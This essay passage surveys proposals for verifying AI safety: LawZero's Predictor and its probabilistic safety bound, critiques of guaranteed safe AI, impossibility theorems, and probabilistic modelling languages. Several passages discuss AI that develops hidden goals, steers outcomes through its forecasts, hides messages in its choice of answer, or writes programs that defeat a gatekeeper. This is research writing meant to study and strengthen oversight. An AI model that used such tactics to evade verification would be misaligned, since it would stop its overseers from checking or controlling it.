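The Predictor is also supposed to have no incentive to influence events. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He could predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly. To remove this incentive, developers score the Predictor only against a fixed dataset during training. They may not choose between versions according to what happened after people used them, and they may add new observations only to the dataset for a later training run. LawZero calls this "consequence-invariance".

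The Predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers, since a flood warning might lead the owner to rent another pump. Training therefore includes questions about what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, regardless of the answer it would actually give. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering these hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

### The 2026 safety argument

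*Safety from Honesty* makes a two-part argument, starting with accuracy. Only the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data) gets a perfect score in training, so the Predictor should approach it with enough data and computing power.

No real Predictor will be perfect, so the second part asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous one. A Predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Bengio and colleagues prove that

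$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Suppose randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

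The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes C is finite. Nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, so the case for safety depends on informal arguments that both are small. C should be small because nothing in training rewards harm, and R because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 100 dangerous misjudgements about each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20000.

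This is the same assumption that made the second pump reassuring, and it is much less plausible here. A Predictor that misunderstands one warning sign could make the same mistake in all 10,000 cases, so the share might be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues describe the calculation as illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence. They also accept that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if training barely penalises the relevant errors. The theorem helps identify what has to be small, but it gives no reason to believe any particular number.

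The argument also assumes that the data are informative and that nobody chose them to cause harm. It needs a working method for sorting facts from claims, for which the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm. It further assumes that a perfect Predictor would be safe over a long series of answers, which isn't guaranteed because many small risks can add up. The theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, so it would not count a hazard that the data do not reveal.

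The paper excludes deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, the safety of any agent built around the Predictor, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says that the argument is "not an absolute guarantee". The theorem concerns only a Predictor that develops hidden goals, whereas a verifier for the hospital would be meant to limit harm from every cause in its written model.

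The paper reports no experiments. It proposes training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. It also proposes testing whether the Predictor treats "X is true" differently from "someone said X", and whether its answers stay consistent when people paraphrase or translate a question.

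### Hidden goals, hidden knowledge and time

A system trained only to predict might still develop goals. The 2025 plan argues that a theory containing a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe, which makes it less probable. This applies to the theories the system considers, but a goal could also arise in the network's weights without being part of any theory. The 2026 paper acknowledges this possibility and argues that such Predictors are rare and that training does not favour them.

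Consequence-invariance rules out some kinds of steering. In one example, a number moves left or right at random, and the Predictor's forecasts influence its direction. If the Predictor must treat left and right as mirror images, it cannot push the number towards +5 from both sides. It could still push it towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues admit that the property is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

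A related objection is that a network may contain information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must express its reasoning as statements, and that training penalises explanations with inconsistent probabilities. They concede that this is only a partial solution, since some of the network's knowledge may be impossible to put into words. They also argue that a network hiding something dangerous would have to make many coordinated errors, but this argument again depends on R and C being small.

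In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) thinks that a world model used as a guardrail has to be symbolic AI or conventional software. He compares a neural network to a calculator that looks up products in an enormous unexplained table. If the calculator passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 answers are right. This is too pessimistic as a general claim, because people can prove some properties of networks, such as robustness to small changes in the input. But nobody has proved that a network's estimates of harm are accurate across a hospital.

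Scientist AI may also arrive too late. Bengio and colleagues plan for this by working on short-term and long-term versions in parallel. The short-term guardrail would be an existing language model trained further to explain risks. That is practical, but the model would already have learned to imitate people, which the long-term design is meant to avoid. The long-term version has to be trained from scratch, and they say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the largest AI companies using a training method that nobody has shown to work at that scale.

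### What would favour the Predictor

A good first test would use a domain where researchers can calculate the right answers. They could write a large fault tree, generate maintenance records and reports from fallible engineers based on it, and train a Predictor on these without showing it the tree. Researchers could then use an exact solver to check the Predictor's estimates for rare failures and unfamiliar actions. If the errors stayed within the Predictor's stated margins, even when people searched for questions it would get wrong, amortised inference would look much safer.

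The next test would be on a real hospital ward that experts had also modelled by hand. The Predictor would have the better case if it missed fewer harmful actions than the written model, with no more false alarms. That result would suggest that the causes the experts left out mattered more than the network's errors. But the trial could settle the question only for moderate risks because, as with the self-driving car, there would be too few harmless actions to confirm a very low rate of harm. For rates that low, a proof from a written model would still be better evidence if its assumptions were sound.

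## The case that verification against a world model cannot deliver

A proof from a written model is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Sceptics doubt that anyone can write sound assumptions about the things that would make powerful AI dangerous, such as pathogens or human minds. Most of them support formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, but object to extending it from software to the physical world.

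Much of their criticism is aimed at Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), who argued in *Provably safe systems* that provable compliance is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), and expected it to be feasible soon. Dalrymple and colleagues make a weaker claim, because their guarantees can allow a stated probability of harm.

### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique begins with engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who used a verification tool to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code. The proof did not guarantee a successful landing, or even rule out a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure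 rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson concludes that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. A program consists of symbols with exact rules, but biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules to reason from. He adds that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money, so somebody would already be selling one if such proofs were remotely practical. The lack of such a product is reasonable evidence that they are not, although proofs have also been rare because they took so much expert labour, and AI is reducing the labour required.

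Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted the machines that make DNA to run only with a proof of safety. According to Dickson, predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulator would also need starting data. Google researchers' map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

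In a defence of guaranteed safe AI that responds to Dickson and other critics, Ammann uses the virus to illustrate her point that a model can be accurate without being exact. She argues that to show a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. That means modelling a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a body. Ammann concedes that this is still too hard today and that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies. The check also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson points out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells.

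Omohundro instead proposes that a biosafety board keep a list of permitted sequences, so the proof would only have to show that the machine cannot make anything else. This looks much more achievable, but it leaves the hard part of the problem, deciding which sequences are safe, to the board.

Supporters also say that Dickson criticizes a promise of zero failures that most of them never made. He replies that small failure rates are not good enough against an attacker. If a machine makes a pathogen in 1% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. He also suspects that a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much work as one with almost 100%, since both would need a detailed simulation. That is plausible for the virus, where most of the work is building any usable model. It isn't true of the basement, where engineers who knew each pump's failure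 rate only to within a factor of six could still show that the flood risk was below 0.2%.

Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but not much with models. He says an AGI is equivalent to a human expert, and experts have already spent millions of hours on these sciences. This is his weakest argument, because AI could do the same work far faster and more cheaply. It would still have to wait for laboratory measurements, though.

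His last objection is that a certificate is hard to match to a physical machine. Even if a proof about a DNA machine is correct, the buyer has to know that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but rivals who check each other's certificates would still have to trust the hardware or inspect it.

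### Short guarantees and narrow domains

Models usually get less reliable the further ahead they predict, so Ammann suggests verifying only a short period at a time. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system while a simple, trusted backup controller stands by. The verifier checks only that the backup could still return the system to safety over the next two steps, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. If the check fails, the backup takes over at once.

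In the basement, the AI might switch the pumps on and off to save electricity, and a float switch would serve as a backup, turning both on when the water reaches a certain height. The verifier would need to show only that the pumps could still clear the water a minute or two from now, so it would not need to forecast a week of rain.

This is a good answer for systems that can recover, though the verifier may still be unable to give useful results about the distant future. It doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo. The backup can restart a pump, but it can't recall a pathogen or a published secret. Someone also has to establish which situations the backup can handle, and that requires a model too.

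Ammann also limits the approach to domains, such as electricity grids and supply chains, that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate. She excludes chatbots because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular people do, unless individual differences average out. A hospital falls only partly within these limits, because demand for beds averages out over thousands of patients but a nurse's misreading of one label does not.

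These limits exclude many of Dickson's examples. He asked how anyone could prove that a chatbot's reply would never spread misinformation, and Ammann agrees that guaranteed safe AI is the wrong tool for that. This is a large exclusion, because language models are the most widely used form of advanced AI.

It is also hard to reconcile with the kind of AI she has in mind, which might be able to manipulate anyone who reads its output. She proposes restricting what the AI can communicate. It must prove that its answer is the only correct one, so it can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, the AI could hide a ten-bit message in its choice.

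Few practical problems have only one acceptable answer. A hundred pumps, for example, could have an enormous number of safe maintenance schedules. Ammann therefore suggests limiting the information in the AI's choice instead of requiring a unique answer. A specification could also require the cheapest safe schedule and break ties alphabetically, but then the AI would have to prove that no cheaper schedule exists, which may be much harder than proving that its own is safe.

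### Moving the problem into the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI proposal was drafted and declined an offer to co-author it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says that checking an AI against a world model has not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would prefer to spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it will.

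The basement program leaves out a burst water main, so a list of threats would be at least as good at catching one. But a list would not show that servicing one pump makes a flood ten times more likely. A written model is worth the effort when the danger comes from a combination of known causes, but it helps much less when nobody has thought of the cause.

Some supporters of formal methods accept most of this. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), an essay by one of them, says that proofs of software correctness give assurance that the code matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

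Hatfield-Dodds goes further and dismisses the idea that anyone will find sound approximations of complicated systems that are tight enough to be useful. Omohundro gives a simple example of how bounds can get too loose. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a basic checker that handles the two x's separately can establish only that the result lies between −1 and 1. That bound is correct but uninformative, and in a long calculation the looseness can grow until the bounds allow anything.

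Splitting the range into ten equal parts narrows the answer to between −0.1 and 0.1, and a more sophisticated checker would account for both x's being the same number. But tracking every connection among many variables can take exponential time. So Hatfield-Dodds is right that soundness alone is easy to achieve and of little use. Useful bounds do sometimes exist, as the basement example shows, but each domain has to be checked separately.

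He also argues that monitoring an AI for anomalies would be pointless if its safety were really guaranteed. This seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can reveal when it isn't. His complaint makes more sense as a criticism of the word "guaranteed", which suggests an unconditional promise.

His most damaging charge is that advocates describe closed, well-understood systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but powerful AI in the open world when asked why it matters. He admits that these are often different advocates. Ammann replies that one general method could produce many narrow applications, and that securing power grids and other infrastructure would leave a rogue AI with less to attack. Her answer is consistent, but it changes the goal from controlling a dangerous AI to limiting what it can damage. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours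 using AI to write verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds wants to see a demonstration of the approach. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) listed 14 projects that could advance it, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a compact test of the whole disagreement and bet Goldhaber $10,000 to $1,000 that it would not be produced.

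Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified lock design that rules out mechanical picking and allows at least 1,000 different keys, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, and they can study the design first. Hatfield-Dodds wins if somebody succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail. If no credible attempt takes place, each man gives half his stake to charity.

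At these odds, Hatfield-Dodds should expect to lose money unless he is more than 91% sure of winning. The lock is a good test because it requires a model of physical parts, a specification and a defence against intelligent attackers, yet is far simpler than a power grid. Even so, the specification is difficult because it has to define "picking" broadly enough to cover methods nobody has thought of. If the deadline passes because nobody tried to build the lock, Hatfield-Dodds will win, but this will be little evidence of whether it was possible.

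Hatfield-Dodds has also called guaranteed safe AI vaporware, a product that is announced but never delivered. Supporters initially answered that the proposal was less than a year old and funded projects were under way. This defence has weakened now that ARIA has postponed its demonstrations in physical systems. Dalrymple himself has turned towards moral realism as a route to aligned AI, according to *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him. His turn is a reason to ask what changed his mind, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can model a power grid.

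### Two impossibility theorems

Two papers from 2026 claim mathematical limits on verification. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) has the stronger result. In its setup, a gatekeeper reads the code of each program an AI submits and decides whether it may run. A program is unsafe if it ever performs some forbidden operation, such as opening a safe. The gatekeeper uses a finite rulebook, which approves a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The rulebook is sound if it never approves an unsafe program.

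Suppose a program is unsafe if it opens a vault, and a rulebook is sound if no unsafe program can be proved safe under it. For any sound rulebook, we can write a program that searches for a proof of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the vault if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would eventually find it and open the vault, so an unsafe program would have been proved safe. Because the rulebook is sound, no such proof exists. The search therefore never succeeds and the vault stays shut, so the program is safe but cannot be proved safe under the rulebook. Adding a rule for this one program creates a new rulebook, and the same method produces another safe program that cannot be proved safe under it.

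This contradicts an argument Omohundro makes for formal methods, that by Gödel's completeness theorem every safety property that holds has a formal proof. The theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. Whether a particular program ever opens the safe is a question about one structure, the ordinary whole numbers, and any fixed set of sound axioms will leave some such questions unanswered.

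A practical version of the problem remains even if programs may run for only T steps. The gatekeeper can then check any program by running it for T steps in isolation. But a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then act contrary to the verdict, so a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes take about T steps, even if it analyzes the code instead of running it.

Such programs are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running each one for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. This result offers limited reassurance about AI safety, because the AI might be trying to defeat the check.

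But the gatekeeper can simply refuse anything it cannot certify. The Linux kernel already does this with small add-on programs, running them only if its verifier can prove them safe. The theorem allows this approach, but it means refusing some safe and useful programs. In Pérez-Acle's tests on tiny machines, a crude rule that banned any mention of the forbidden operation approved 71.9% of safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Better methods proved 98.2% of a separate set of 483,641 short programs either safe or unsafe. When the requirement was that a program must not leak a secret, they could reach a verdict on only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known.

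An AI seeking approval for its plans can also write them in a form that is easy to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues want plans to come with proofs largely for this reason. The theorem doesn't establish how many useful plans can be written this way, which is a practical question. It also doesn't apply to a model as small as the basement example, which has only eight possible worlds to check.

The other result uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one string. He proves that, for any fixed sound proof system and any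 large enough n, the system cannot prove that a particular string both complies with the policy and has complexity above n.

Suppose such a proof existed. A short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the string. The program needs to contain only the search procedure and the number n, so its length grows roughly with the logarithm of n. For large n the program is much shorter than n, so it would be a short description of a string that was proved to have none, which is a contradiction.

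The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity. The proof system cannot prove that the string is complex, and it still couldn't if the policy allowed everything. If the policy is that the water level must stay below 30 centimetres, a checker can read through a million random-looking measurements and confirm that each is below 30, without knowing anything about their complexity. The theorem therefore gives almost no reason to doubt that AI safety checks can work.

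The objections from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are a more serious problem for guaranteed safe AI than either theorem, because even a perfect verifier would have to work from a model that somebody had written.

### Cyc and the argument from computation

The history of AI gives another reason to doubt that anyone will write such models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, made good progress at first, and then lost to general methods that used more computation. It happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

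Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to write down knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense by encoding it as logical statements, for example that people stay dead once they die. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules. Three decades later, after more than 1,000 person-years of work, Cyc had over 24 million rules and assertions. It found some commercial uses but never became the general intelligence Lenat had hoped for. Neural networks trained on ordinary text, without hand-written common-sense rules, now answer everyday questions far better.

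Cyc is strong evidence against trying to model everything, but weaker evidence against modeling one power grid, because that model can leave out nearly all of common sense. Sutton's examples are also about performance. In chess and Go, learning replaced human strategy, but programmers still supplied the rules, which correspond to a world model. That division isn't firm, because DeepMind's MuZero later reached a superhuman level in both games without being given the rules.

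Ammann argues that Sutton's lesson supports her approach, because it favours learning and search, and she wants AI to use both to write models and find proofs. Language models can already write models as code, which removes much of the labour that slowed Cyc down. But she doesn't want to automate the work completely, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could put errors into the model meant to restrain it. She wants human experts to stay in charge and the finished model to remain open to human audit.

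That makes reading the statements the bottleneck, rather than writing them. A person who checked one of Cyc's 24 million statements every minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to check them all. A model of a single hospital should be much smaller, but that expectation could be wrong, since Lenat's estimate for Cyc was too low by a factor of about a hundred.

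## What these languages can and cannot express

Languages that combine logic with probability differ in how much of the world they can describe. A hospital, for example, has patients it has not yet admitted, staff who do unexpected things, and machines whose exact failure rates are unknown. The languages can be roughly ordered by how much they can express, and each increase makes something else harder.

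### Known objects

Bayesian networks, which have fixed lists of variables, are the least expressive of these languages. Markov logic and ProbLog come next, adding general rules about objects and relations.

Russell points out that Markov logic weights fitted to one number of objects don't carry over to another, and that adding irrelevant objects can change an answer by any amount. *Probabilities of the third type* (Weitkämper, 2022) works through an example in a related language, where a weight is multiplied by a count. Suppose the count is the number of vaccinated people, and it affects everyone's chance of falling ill. In a sample of 100 people, ten are vaccinated and ten are ill, which gives a weight of about −0.2. The full population has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are vaccinated and 100 are ill. The same weight gives each person in the full population less than one chance in a billion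 of being ill, when the true rate is one in ten. A model fitted to one ward could fail in this way across a whole hospital. The ProbLog model of the basement doesn't have this problem, because adding a pump leaves the other pumps' failure rates at 0.01.

Most of these languages also cannot refer directly to proportions, which epidemic plans often depend on. For example, schools might close once 1% of the population is infected. Weitkämper describes two extensions that add proportions, one for thresholds like this and one for risks that rise smoothly with the proportion.

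A more basic limit is that whoever writes the model has to list every object in advance. The general rules are then shorthand for a long but finite list of statements about those objects, which is why Belle calls the underlying logic of most of the field "essentially propositional".

### Unknown objects

Languages of this kind assume that every object has a name and that different names refer to different objects. In Russell's example, a system knows that Bill is the father of William and of Junior. Under these assumptions, Bill has exactly two children. Without them, he could have one or more, because William and Junior might be the same person and he might have other children.

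Uncertainty about whether two names refer to the same object can matter for safety. Suppose the maintenance register lists "pump A" and "the north pump", and there is a 10% chance that both entries describe the same machine. The probability that every pump fails is then 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00109, which raises the flood risk to 0.0021, above the limit of 0.002. A model that treats the two names as two pumps would put the flood risk at 0.0011, and the basement would be approved.

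BLOG, a language that Russell and colleagues introduced in 2005, drops both assumptions. A BLOG model generates a possible world step by step, and some steps add objects. One of Russell's examples, with up to three earthquake regions and up to four houses in each, takes only a few lines to write but has 317,680,374 possible worlds. Given evidence, such a model can infer which objects exist, as the earthquake-monitoring system NET-VISA does from seismic signals.

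ProbLog's relatives can imitate part of this. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) gives a program that draws a random number of balls and then numbers them. The language in *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) has a syntax for models with unknown objects, such as speeding cars whose number plates aren't known in advance, but its semantics did not yet cover them, so those models had no defined meaning. Borrowing BLOG's semantics would not be enough, because BLOG doesn't support combining several rules for one event, as the basement program does for a flood.

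The languages Russell calls open-universe also make models harder to check. A BLOG model is well formed only if it has no circular dependencies or endless chains of causes. No algorithm can decide this for every model, though simple tests are enough for many. Answers take longer to compute. In *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (2012), Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues found general methods far less efficient than those for more restricted languages, and substantially improved the general ones.

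### General programs and the limits of conditioning

General probabilistic programs are the most expressive option, since they can use continuous quantities, loops and recursion. Such a program could model the basement's water level minute by minute as rain falls at a random rate. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, note that the most expressive probabilistic programming languages can all describe exactly the distributions that a computer with a source of random bits can sample from to any accuracy.

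The steps overlap somewhat, because logical languages can also handle continuous quantities. *Symbolic Logic meets Machine Learning* (Belle, 2020) describes weighted model integration, which extends weighted model counting to statements such as "pump A has failed and the water is above 30 centimetres".

General programs are easy to misread because, in many of these languages, calling a random function twice gives two separate results. If a program checks in two places whether pump A has failed, the pump can be both working and broken in the same run, unless the programmer has made the program store and reuse the first result. In BLOG this can't happen, because each expression has a single value in each possible world.

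The more fundamental problem is conditioning, which means updating probabilities on evidence. This is simple in principle when outcomes are discrete. In Russell's example, a program rolls three dice, and we want the probability that the second die is even given that the total is 13. Of the 21 rolls that total 13, 12 have an even second die, so the probability is 4/7.

This method fails for continuous quantities. The probability that the water is exactly 12.3 centimetres deep is zero, so the usual calculation would divide zero by zero. Mathematicians can still define conditional probabilities in such cases, but Ackerman and colleagues prove that there is no general method for computing them, not even a slow one. They construct two random numbers that a computer can generate together to any accuracy. The relationship between the two encodes how long every computer program takes to stop. An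 algorithm that computed the distribution of the first number given the second could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

This theorem matters less for safety than it might seem. Ackerman and colleagues also prove that conditioning is computable when the variables are discrete, and when a measurement includes independent noise with a sufficiently smooth distribution. Real gauges are noisy, so a realistic model of the gauge may well avoid the problem. The theorem rules out a method that works for every model, but a model of a hospital may not need one. Speed is a more practical concern, since a computable answer might still take centuries to compute.

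Another approach is to keep a rich language but limit the proofs. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (Ge, Juba and Nilsson, 2025) allows continuous quantities and an unknown or even infinite number of objects. The user writes constraints, which may fit many distributions, and the method looks for bounds that hold in all of them. To prove a bound, it assumes the bound is false and tries to combine the constraints with squared expressions, which are never negative. If the resulting sum equals −1 when the assumption implies it cannot be negative, the assumption is false and the bound holds.

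Chebyshev's inequality is one bound that can be proved this way. If the water level has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the chance that it is at least 20 centimetres from its average is at most 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution. The proof would also make a good certificate, because checking the algebra is much easier than finding it.

If the degree of the polynomials and the number of variables per rule are capped, the search takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. However, the method then misses any bound whose proof needs a degree above the cap. In the worst case, the required degree grows with the number of variables, and the search becomes exponential.

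### Feedback and counterfactuals

A safety case for a real system needs several of these features at once. The common foundation Ammann wants would have to combine continuous physics with discrete control, random surroundings with predictable software, and ordinary components with neural networks.

Feedback is awkward to express because Bayesian networks and BLOG forbid circular dependencies. In a basement with a float switch, for example, the water level controls the pumps and the pumps change the water level. A modeler can break the circle by dividing time into steps, so that the level in one minute affects the pumps in the next, but this adds a copy of the variables for every minute.

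Ammann also wants specifications that limit the risk of harm compared with doing nothing. That requires counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened otherwise. The basement program can provide them if its rules describe real causes. We keep the basic facts of a possible world fixed, remove the maintenance, and apply the rules again. Suppose pump A would have worked, pump B fails and the power stays on. The basement then floods if pump A is out for maintenance, but would have stayed dry otherwise. This world has probability 0.0098901, while the total flood risk during maintenance is 0.01099. So if the basement floods during maintenance, there is a 90% chance that the maintenance caused it.

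### Ranges instead of single numbers

To represent Knightian uncertainty, a model needs a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of just one. A standard example is an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are an unknown mix of green and blue. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing green could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues already allows credal sets, because its world models can return a set of distributions for each action.

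*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a working language for such models, called IMP. Besides ordinary random choices, it has choices whose probability is unknown. In the earlier example, each pump's weekly failure rate lies between 0.005 and 0.03. For each pump, the modeller writes a choice of unknown probability between the two extreme rates, which also covers every rate in between.

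| Pump A's failure rate | Pump B's failure rate | Both fail | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.00102 |
| 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.00015 | 0.00115 |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.00015 | 0.00115 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.00190 |

Checking these four combinations is enough. If one pump's rate is fixed, the flood risk changes linearly with the other's, so the highest risk is at one end of the range. The worst case is 1 − 0.999 × 0.9991 = 0.0018991, which is under the limit of 0.002.

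IMP uses the same weighted model counting as ordinary probabilistic languages, with different weights for each combination. Each additional unknown doubles the number of combinations, which adds to the computation required.

Probability ranges can also widen quickly. In one of Liell-Cock and Staton's examples, each of a robot's moves succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The chance that two moves both succeed is between 0.36 and 0.81. The chance that ten moves all succeed would be between 0.006 and 0.35, a range too wide for most decisions. A hospital model with long chains of uncertain steps could have the same problem.

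The author also has to decide which unknowns are the same. If both pumps come from one production batch and share an unknown failure rate, servicing pump A is exactly as risky as servicing pump B. With separate unknowns, one could be about five times as risky as the other. IMP handles this by naming each unknown. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024), which presents the theory behind the language, proves that named unknowns never give looser bounds than the standard approach and sometimes give tighter ones. The standard approach lets one unknown depend on how another choice turned out, even if the author meant them to be separate.

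### People as unconstrained choices

Dalrymple and colleagues would list what people might do instead of predicting what they will do. A logic program can express such a choice with two rules: the technician restores the pump unless she forgets, and she forgets unless she restores it. The rules allow either outcome without favouring one. *On the Semantics and Complexity of Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2017) defends a credal semantics that allows both outcomes and gives the tightest probability bounds that follow from the rules alone.

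A positive result therefore holds whatever the technician does, but it is harder to get. In the week after a service, the worst case is that pump A is still switched off, so the flood risk is 0.01099 and the verifier rejects the service. If the list also includes "switches off both pumps", a flood is certain in the worst case, so no limit below 100% can be met.

Adding a modest assumption helps a lot. If the technician forgets after at most 2% of services, independently of everything else, the flood risk is at most 0.0013. The verifier could accept a forgetting rate of up to about 9%, a limit that a building manager could compare with past records.

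The independence assumption is essential here. A saboteur might also switch off pump A in only 2% of weeks, but choose the weeks when pump B has already failed. Pump B fails in only 1% of weeks, so the saboteur could cover them all, and the flood risk would be 0.01099 again. IMP can describe the saboteur too, but the modeller has to anticipate this possibility and add a separate unknown for what happens when pump B has failed.

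### What ARIA's theorists have produced

Staton leads one of the theory projects that ARIA funds, and Fabio Zanasi of University College London leads another. Much of this work uses string diagrams, which are boxes joined by wires, with exact rules for when two diagrams mean the same thing. People can read the diagrams as pictures, and computers can manipulate them as formulas.

*Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) adds a second kind of wire to string diagrams. In one application, the extra wires help represent programs that combine random choices, unconstrained choices and conditioning. In another, they represent interventions on a Bayesian network, such as forcing a pump to be off. A third covers continuous quantities with normal distributions.

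These are useful components, and IMP shows that some of the theory can run on a computer, but they are far from a language for hospitals. IMP builds everything from yes-or-no choices, and its examples are urns, robots and puzzles. The 2024 theory leaves out recursion. The theory projects were meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for models, specifications and proofs. Ammann still plans a reference definition and results on how models can be combined.

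### Knowing what to write

Even with a perfect language, someone would still have to find the right program to write in it. Some probabilistic program presumably describes the human immune system well enough to predict every dangerous drug reaction, and a general language can express it, but nobody knows what that program is.

Harm is a good test case because Dalrymple and colleagues define it briefly enough to write in many languages. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and a default utility represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different action would have led to a better one.

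Suppose a hospital's AI gives the last free bed to one of two patients, and the other gets worse at home. She would have done better with the bed, so under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of harm, the AI harmed her if her outcome was worse than the default. It probably was if the default is that patients who need a bed get one, but it may not have been if the default is that the hospital is full. The formula is the same in both cases, and improving the language would not settle which default is right. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and say that implementing it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

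A specification could instead use something easier to measure, such as the number of patients who fall, but an AI could reduce falls by keeping everyone in bed. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes may work in normal situations and fail once a capable AI optimises for them. They also suggest a specification could use a neural network to recognise concepts that are hard to define, but then people could no longer read that part of the specification.

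Simplifying a model also takes knowledge. *Abstracting Probabilistic Models* (Belle, 2018) defines when a simple probabilistic model is faithful to a detailed one, for finite domains. In one example, merging "medium" and "hard" courses into "not easy" preserves the answers to many questions. In another, computer science courses are usually hard and physics courses usually easy, so a merged category of "science" courses has no obvious probability of being hard. Belle's definitions can help check a simplification, but only if somebody has already written the detailed model.

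### What would settle the matter

ARIA's programme ends in late 2027. Engineers could then test its reference definition by translating an existing safety case for a hospital ventilator into the new language, including its equations, failure rates and assumptions about nurses. If the translation kept every assumption and the model gave the same answers as the specialist tools, expressiveness would no longer be a serious objection for systems of that kind. The objection would remain if the engineers had to remove the feedback or replace ranges with single numbers.

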